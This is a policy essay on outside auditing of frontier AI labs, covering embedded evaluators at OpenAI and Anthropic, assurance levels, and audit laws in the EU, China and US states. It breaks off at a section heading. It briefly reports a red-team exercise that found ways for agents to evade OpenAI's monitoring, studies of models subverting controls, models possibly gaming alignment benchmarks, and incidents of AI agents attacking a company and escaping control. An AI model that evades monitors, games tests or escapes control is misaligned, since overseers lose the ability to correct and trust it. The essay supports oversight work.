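On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. It had signalled in September that it might ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's four areas and seven principles for outside assessors included time for the company to fix problems before the public hears of them.

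Most of the details come from the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe much tighter limits than METR works under at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
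| Access | About the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception |
| Company's hold over the report | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; formal confirmation of what employees say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

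OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they ask for. Transluce receives no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full version of the findings.

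The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because such models can already be dangerous. Transluce will see at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds, so only OpenAI and its committee would learn of a bad result.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar limit on Apollo's team. The team can't publish something an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, they can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. OpenAI may have good reason to worry that Apollo will publish a remark it misunderstood, but employees might speak less freely if they know management must sign off on their words.

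METR has more freedom, but within a narrow area. OpenAI chose the subject, its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so far, and METR will choose what to look for in that run within the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest even if it receives no fee.

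In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

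In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, in settings where this could do great harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section for METR. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had started before the October access terms, so Anthropic could still have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

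Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

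The private version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers more worried about Anthropic's monitoring because they suggested it was weaker than the public evidence implied. This is good evidence for giving auditors confidential material, even in a short review, since a careful outsider who read only the published report would have been too reassured.

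But the reviewers could only judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence in its report. In this review, they couldn't rerun Anthropic's tests, search its logs for incidents the report had missed, or ask staff whether the safeguards worked as described in practice. If Anthropic had made an honest mistake in collecting the evidence, the reviewers would probably have repeated it.

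A verdict that depends on limited capability also goes out of date quickly. In another assessment, published in November, METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even at the lower end, a review of July's models that appears in late October provides little information about the models that follow.

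METR had much better access for the November work. Over eleven weeks at Anthropic, its team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. With the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, this took a little over six person-months. Even this unusually deep assessment was smaller than the most demanding tests, which the experts consulted by Stein and colleagues expected to take 10 to 100 person-months each.

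Better access didn't make METR more lenient. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, though, because, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate of the pace of progress. The rules for the accompanying review let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR's team had arrived in August, before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended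 on it.

Private assessments can change what a company does. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. No regulator was involved, but the process depended on OpenAI's willingness to be tested and to act on the results.

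### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely, so they shouldn't all support the same claim of safety. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels depend on how long the auditors work, what they can see, and how much they have to trust the company.

At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the developer, as in the three-week cyberattack test described earlier. At level 2, they also look at how the organisation works and check more of its statements against internal evidence. Audits at this level could catch a company that tests one model carefully while using a more dangerous one internally.

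Level 3 requires deeper and more sustained access, so that auditors rely much less on what the company tells them. Level 4 is continuous checking that should work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" because rival countries could rely on it in an agreement to limit AI. Auditors would need ways to establish that a developer isn't hiding a model or a training run, which is much harder than testing a model the developer has handed over.

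In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level 1, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review fits level 1 at best, because nobody tested a model for it. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come closer to level 2, because METR could interview staff and compare the company's claims with internal data. OpenAI's pilots will see some of the same kinds of evidence but cover only selected parts of the company. None of these arrangements could rule out determined deception, because the companies still control the systems the auditors use.

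Such labels would help customers, who have little time to read access agreements. They would also give companies a new reason to shop around for auditors, because an auditor who awards level 2 more easily would be popular. Someone independent would have to check how auditors assign the levels.

### Who wants audits

Brundage and colleagues hope insurers, investors and large customers will create demand for audits before the law requires them. Insurers have the best financial reason to want strict audits, because they pay if the auditor misses a problem. For this reason, American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electrical products were causing fires. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, similarly combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard.

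Relying on insurers to hire specialists who study AI risks should work for common, moderate losses, such as an agent giving customers the wrong refund. It is less likely to work for a catastrophe, because an insurer can't estimate the odds from past claims and couldn't pay for the damage. The insurer would probably exclude the risk from the policy instead of hiring specialists to study it.

Investors have become more interested in safety. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic, which planned a stock market listing at a valuation above $2 trillion, was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems wouldn't disrupt it. It also reports that the company devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. But investors mainly want to know about risks to the share price, and those who already own shares before a listing may prefer a short, reassuring audit to one that finds problems.

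Large business customers tend to ask for certificates they already understand. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that an accredited certifier had approved its management system under ISO 42001, an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Many firms sell such audits, which supports Stein and colleagues' view that private auditors can handle much of the governance work. However, the certificate only confirms that a company has certain processes and provides very little information about what its next model can do.

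Governments can require more auditing from the companies they buy from. The US already requires outside assessments of many cloud services before federal agencies use them, and it could make an AI audit a condition of a contract. That would give it considerable influence without a general law, but only over companies that want its business. Regulators also buy expertise directly, as the European AI Office does by paying METR for technical help with assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

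None of these groups clearly rewards rigour on the most dangerous risks. METR and Transluce don't charge the companies for embedded work, but they could still face some of the pressure that made paid auditors lenient in other industries. If an evaluator that depends on access loses it, the organisation can't publish the research that attracts its donors and staff.

METR's published conclusions don't look lenient, and as a donor-funded organisation it also has a reputation for honesty to protect. The effect of relying on companies for access is easier to see in the terms auditors accept. OpenAI offered less access than Altman had promised, and four respected organisations still accepted because limited access is better than none. If one had refused, OpenAI could have given its place to another organisation. A legal duty to be audited would help only if it also set a minimum level of access,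 since companies could otherwise buy the easiest audit that complied.

### A small group of evaluators

Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI have named six current or planned evaluators, and only METR is on both lists. Some of the others cover different subjects. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks and couldn't easily replace Goodfire in a study of a model's internals. A developer seeking a second opinion on one kind of risk may therefore have only one or two evaluators to choose from.

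Much of METR's recent work also depends on access to one company, Anthropic. METR's list of updates shows eight assessments of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and practices between March and early November 2026, and six of them concern Anthropic.

Private auditing is attracting money faster than people. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, around 40 times what CAISI was due to receive in 2026.

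Accenture can recruit many more people than METR can, and it already knows how businesses use AI. But it makes money by helping clients adopt AI systems, including Anthropic's, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting them. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until there are, much of the new money in this market will come from a company under evaluation and one of its business partners.

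Small evaluators also have to protect the secrets they receive. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Embedding reduces this risk because evaluators can leave most confidential material on the developer's computers.

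### Is the field ready for mandatory audits?

Auditors have supported legally required audits for several years. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, as well as formal evaluation of auditors, but only "potentially" a system for accrediting them.

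Most of those auditors were checking systems such as hiring tools for bias, so the 189 organisations can't be counted on to supply people who could test the latest models for biological weapons knowledge. Auditors also stand to gain from a law that requires companies to use them.

Surveys of experts on advanced AI found similar support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 51 of the 92 experts approached that spring. Of the 51, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should commission third-party model audits before deployment. The question was about good practice, so respondents could agree and still oppose a legal requirement. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways of reducing risk. Outside audits before deployment were among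 the three that stood out, with more than 60% agreement that they would be effective in each of the four risk areas covered. Neither survey measured whether audits reduce harm, and both predate embedded evaluation.

Through trade groups such as BSA, software companies have objected that AI auditing is too immature for legal mandates. Without agreed standards or a recognised profession, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system, and a company would have no fair way to know what it must do to pass. A mandate would also create immediate demand for qualified auditors, who take years to train.

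This argument also comes from outside the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to prove right or wrong.

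The immaturity of the science is a strong objection to a law that requires auditors to certify a model as safe, but a much weaker one to a law that requires companies to give auditors access. An auditor doesn't need a mature science to establish whether a company follows its published safety policy, monitors its training runs, or gives customers the same model it tested. METR and Redwood Research answered the question about training runs in three weeks. On harder questions, auditors could describe the evidence and how much doubt remains, as METR did in its October review, instead of giving a pass or a fail.

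The field could also take a long time to mature on its own, because auditors develop standards partly by examining real systems and comparing results, which they can't do without access. The secrecy that concerns Cotra could slow this further. If companies redact the evidence behind each verdict, other researchers can't tell which methods worked, and the field might learn very little from ten years of audits. A mandate would need to require that some methods and evidence be published, with a confidential route for material that really is dangerous.

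### Gaps that private auditors can't fill

Voluntary assessment covers only the companies that agree to it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. That is impressive for a pilot without legal force, but each company could have declined, and each could block the disclosure of its non-public information. A developer with worse practices has more reason to stay away. Only a public body, or an auditor with legal powers, can require such a company to open its systems and punish it for hiding a model.

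Auditors also need protection. Under the voluntary agreements, a developer may be able to cut off a critical evaluator, and evaluators without an agreement are more exposed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies' terms of service can discourage independent testing by putting researchers at risk of losing their accounts or facing legal action. It calls on companies to promise not to retaliate against good-faith research. A law could require this of every developer, bar companies from ending an audit because of its findings, and protect employees who speak to auditors. It could also let auditors report an urgent danger to the government without first negotiating redactions.

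Someone also has to deal with bad auditors, and the overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this. Raji and colleagues had suggested a similar board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), drawing on finance and other industries. There are so few evaluators that such a board would have trouble finding inspectors who had never worked with the people they were inspecting. It could start with simple checks, such as whether auditors disclosed their conflicts of interest and whether the test records support their conclusions.

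Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. This should make it easier to compare audits and notice when a company has withheld something. But the standard is voluntary, and accounting firms' reviews of one another didn't prevent Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron. A professional group can criticise or expel a careless evaluator, but unless the law requires accreditation, AI companies can still hire that evaluator.

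## Audit rules in the European Union, China and US states

A law can give auditors rights such as access to the company and protection from dismissal, which Anthropic and OpenAI have so far granted voluntarily. Few laws do this for advanced AI. The EU can fine a developer that refuses to let officials test its model. China checks chatbots before launch, mostly for political and other forbidden content. Illinois has the only American law that requires outside audits of AI developers, but each developer will choose its own auditor.

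### The EU's powers over the most capable models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

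The Act doesn't require an outside audit. The developer collects most of the evidence about its own model, and the Commission's AI Office judges it. If the office isn't satisfied, it can go further:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and for source code.
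3. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.
4. The Commission can then require the developer to comply or to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model or order it off the market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. A company can be fined simply for refusing access for an evaluation, which is the main difference from the British and American testing bodies that work by agreement.

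These are strong powers, but the AI Office doesn't have to use them before a release. It needs a reason to open an evaluation, and it may not find one in a developer's paperwork. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model if they can see the danger from outside the company, but they are unlikely to notice a problem in a model that the company uses only internally. The office also has too few technical staff to examine every major model closely, so most evidence will continue to come from developers.

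### Outside evaluators in the code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to find another way to show that it meets them.

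The safety chapter goes further than the Act on outside audits. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

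The second exception is realistic, because some risks have so few evaluators. But it also means that a risk with no qualified evaluators, which may be one of the least understood, could get no outside test. The AI Office could do the testing with its own staff or appointed experts, but the code doesn't commit it to doing so.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible disclosure. This partly addresses the problem of companies closing researchers' accounts, although the developer still sets the criteria for who gets access.

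Experts drafted the code's general methods under the AI Office's supervision. Each developer fills in the details for its own models and chooses the outside evaluators itself. The office reads the results in a report that the developer must send it.

### Accredited private bodies for high-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing. Most providers of these "high-risk" systems will assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can do so only if they fully follow the EU's harmonised technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body, the kind of accredited private organisation that certified the PIP breast implants.

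Under this system, legislators and standards bodies write the rules, and the notified body collects and judges the evidence. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in products that already need certification, such as many medical devices, goes through the existing process for those products.

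The rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments reportedly accepted those dates in a provisional deal in May 2026. The delay doesn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

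Under the Act, a face recognition system can need a private certificate, while a model that might help someone make a biological weapon doesn't. This is partly because the Act treats biometric systems as products with a set purpose, which a certifier can check against a standard. No such standard exists for the most capable general-purpose models.

### How private audits work under the Digital Services Act

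The EU has more experience with private audits of large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), once the Commission designates a platform or search engine as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the risks its service creates for society.

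The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor can't sell it other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after the audit, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Fees can't depend on the result. Gujarat had a shorter limit of three years, which didn't prevent false reports.

The Commission develops the general audit method, but the platform and its auditor have to work out much of the detail. The auditor collects the evidence and gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The Commission gets the full report and can then investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The public may get a redacted version of the report.

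Platforms published the first round of reports in late November 2024. Auditors, many from the large accounting firms, found that platforms were failing to meet some of their duties. This is some evidence against the worry that paid auditors would approve everything. But in several cases auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most contentious.

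Much of the criticism concerned the benchmarks auditors used to judge the platforms. The DSA requires a platform to take reasonable measures against risks such as harm to children, but doesn't define "reasonable". Auditors can more easily confirm that a company wrote a risk assessment and followed its own procedures than establish whether children are safer. If each platform helps supply the benchmarks for its own audit, readers can't tell whether one platform did better than another or was just judged against easier benchmarks.

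The most important early enforcement case, against X, didn't depend on these audits. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over deceptive "verified" badges, gaps in its advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission could do this because it has its own investigators and can demand data. Otherwise, it would have depended much more on an auditor that X had chosen.

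This also helps explain why Stein and colleagues found a public body involved in all three steps for online platforms, even though private firms do the annual audits. The Commission charges the platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to pay for supervision, so its investigators' budget doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The AI Office has similar powers over AI developers, but it doesn't get information every year from compulsory private audits.

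### China's assessment before launch

China requires more government involvement before a product reaches the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Though formally a filing, this works much like a licence because the company can't normally launch without it.

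In China, a national standards committee, in which companies take part, develops the tests. The company offering the service, or a firm it hires, collects the first round of evidence. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the service themselves, and the national regulator makes the final decision.

The committee's 2024 standard for these assessments listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. Companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The assessor put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which had to answer 90% acceptably. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of questions it should answer. The standard also required checks of the training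 data. In November 2025, a formal national standard replaced the document but kept much of its approach.

A pass mark of 90% allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for insulting or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too lenient if the answers gave working instructions for a biological weapon. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no comparable tests for these dangers.

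Chinese officials mainly want to know whether the public will see content that the law or the Communist Party forbids, which is quite different from the purpose of a safety audit. Some of the tests also protect users, for instance from discrimination or leaks of personal data. The rules don't cover models that a company develops for research or uses only internally.

China has shown that a government can check many AI services before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 had completed the filing. Companies do much of the work, the question banks are easy to reuse, and a service built on a model that has already been through the process gets a simpler registration. These features would not greatly reduce the effort needed for a month-long search for hidden abilities.

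### California and New York require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though they may report that they used none.

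New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Neither law requires an outside audit. The developer writes the plan, collects the evidence and publishes its own account. The state judges whether the developer has broken the law, but it can punish a false statement only if it has some way to find out that the statement is false.

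California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan criticises this dependence on companies in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). She points out that it's unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents under SB 53, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about recent cases of AI agents escaping control comes from voluntary reports.

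### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

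Each developer writes its own risk plan, so it largely sets the standard for its own audit. The law lists ten subjects the plan must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so it could get a good audit by following a lax plan.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The audit clause does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model.

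The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material failures. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have enough authority. This is a governance audit, so it might reveal little about what the model can do.

The audit also covers only part of the law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as an audit of the section on risk plans. That section includes the company's public reports on new models and its summaries of internal risks for the state. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident. This is a serious gap because much of the recent evidence has come from voluntary reports.

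The rules on independence are sensible but limited. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit clause doesn't require rotation, random assignment or re-checks. It's unclear whether a commercial partnership like Anthropic's with Accenture would count as a financial interest.

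Illinois officials may find it hard to check an auditor's work. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper found no explicit right for a state body to see the full report. The Senate's version of the bill exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to receive some, but it doesn't let officials demand them.

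The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $30 billion. The threat of bad publicity probably matters more to the largest developers than the penalty.

The emergency management agency can also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. This is a useful step toward a compulsory levy, but none of the money goes to the auditors.

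### California will recognise auditors

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. One, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The designation resembles the licensing in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets but gives firms much less power.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the final text of the California bill. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency has to decide how auditors can apply, what qualifies them, and when to suspend or remove them. Applicants propose their own tests and methods. They can take payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency also has to consult working groups that include safety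 experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but their employers would benefit from easy criteria.

California's SB 813 explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) or undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". A company might still want an audit because one that followed a recognised standard could help it in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Such an audit is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

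An earlier version would have given companies a much bigger reward for certification. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated private organisation had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Legislators had good reason to drop this presumption, because it would have rewarded developers for seeking out lenient certifiers and made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

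The other new law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, registered auditors couldn't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or personal tie would probably impair their independence. The state could investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry. Virginia has been more cautious, ordering officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work there.

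Illinois requires audits but does not accredit auditors. An Illinois developer could cite a California designation as proof that its auditor is competent, since California will accredit auditors even though it will not require audits. But California's deadline for publishing its accreditation criteria is the day Illinois' audit requirement takes effect, so few auditors are likely to have the designation in time for the first audits.

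### A proposal for state-assigned evaluators

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1). It would place evaluators inside large AI companies, as Anthropic has done with METR, but the state would assign them. Legislators may still change the bill substantially before any vote.

AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report critical incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

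The bill would reach more models than SB 53 by lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Its strictest rules would cover companies that spend more than $100 million a year on advanced AI research and development. Spending is a better test than the $500 million in revenue that Illinois uses, because a well-funded company could build a dangerous model before it sells much.

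If California assigned evaluators, a developer could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, and companies that never volunteer would also be covered. But the few people with the right skills already work with the developers they would evaluate, often under agreements those developers wrote. The state would have to decide whether someone who has spent a year at Anthropic under such an agreement is independent enough to return as the state's evaluator.

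A companion bill, SB 27, would add audits of how developers use their computing power. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide it between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could then limit how much computing power goes into developing more advanced AI. Auditors can check computing records more objectively than they can judge whether a model is safe, although the company would still have to classify each project honestly.

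California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports both bills. Mowshowitz lists several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who back one or both, though that doesn't mean their employers do. A draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years, so AB 1 may not stay in force even if it passes.

### How well the rules fit the risks

The existing rules only partly match a division of audits by criticality, in which governments would do or commission the tests for catastrophic risks and supervised private firms would do routine governance reviews.

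| Rules | Developing the audit | Collecting evidence | Judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | Experts under the AI Office; developers fill in details | Developers and evaluators they choose; the AI Office if it opens an evaluation | AI Office |
| EU, biometric systems that need a certificate | Legislators and standards bodies | Accredited private body, or a public authority for police and border uses | The same body |
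| EU, large online platforms | Commission; platforms and auditors fill in details | Auditors the platforms choose; the Commission in investigations | Auditors, then the Commission |
| China, public AI services | National standards committee | Companies or firms they hire, then officials | Internet regulator |
| Illinois, large developers from 2028 | Developers, within a list of subjects set by law | Auditors the developers choose | Auditors; the attorney general enforces |

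The EU's rules for the most capable models come closest, among laws now in force, to what Stein and colleagues recommend for critical audits, because the AI Office can test a dangerous model itself or appoint experts to do it. But Stein and colleagues would make this the normal way to audit critical risks, while in the EU it is a fallback for when the developer's evidence isn't good enough. If the office rarely uses the power, the system will in practice rely on evaluators that developers choose.

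Illinois's audits concern catastrophic risks, but they mainly check how a company manages those risks. Stein and colleagues would let private auditors do that work under public oversight, so Illinois's use of private auditors fits their theory. Its public oversight is weak, though, because nobody accredits the auditors or inspects their files, and the state may see only a redacted report.

China departs most clearly from the theory. Officials help check hundreds of services for content that is often embarrassing to the government rather than dangerous to the public, but the rules include no comparable test of whether a service would help someone build a weapon. Criticality, as Stein and colleagues define it, can't explain this because it is based on harm to outsiders, and a government may also do its own audits because it wants control.

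Political timing probably explains some of the other gaps. Legislators can require disclosure without first finding qualified auditors or hiring testers, and companies object to it less. Illinois could add an annual audit at little public expense because developers will pay for it. AB 1 would come closest to what criticality predicts, because the state would assign independent evaluators and officials could act on an emergency. Legislators proposed it only after a summer in which AI agents escaped their developers' control.

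## The White House accord and the bills before Congress

Most federal proposals on AI safety now include an outside check on developers, but they differ on who would do the checking. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, each company hires its own auditor. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the kind of private auditor that California plans to recognise.

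### What six companies promised

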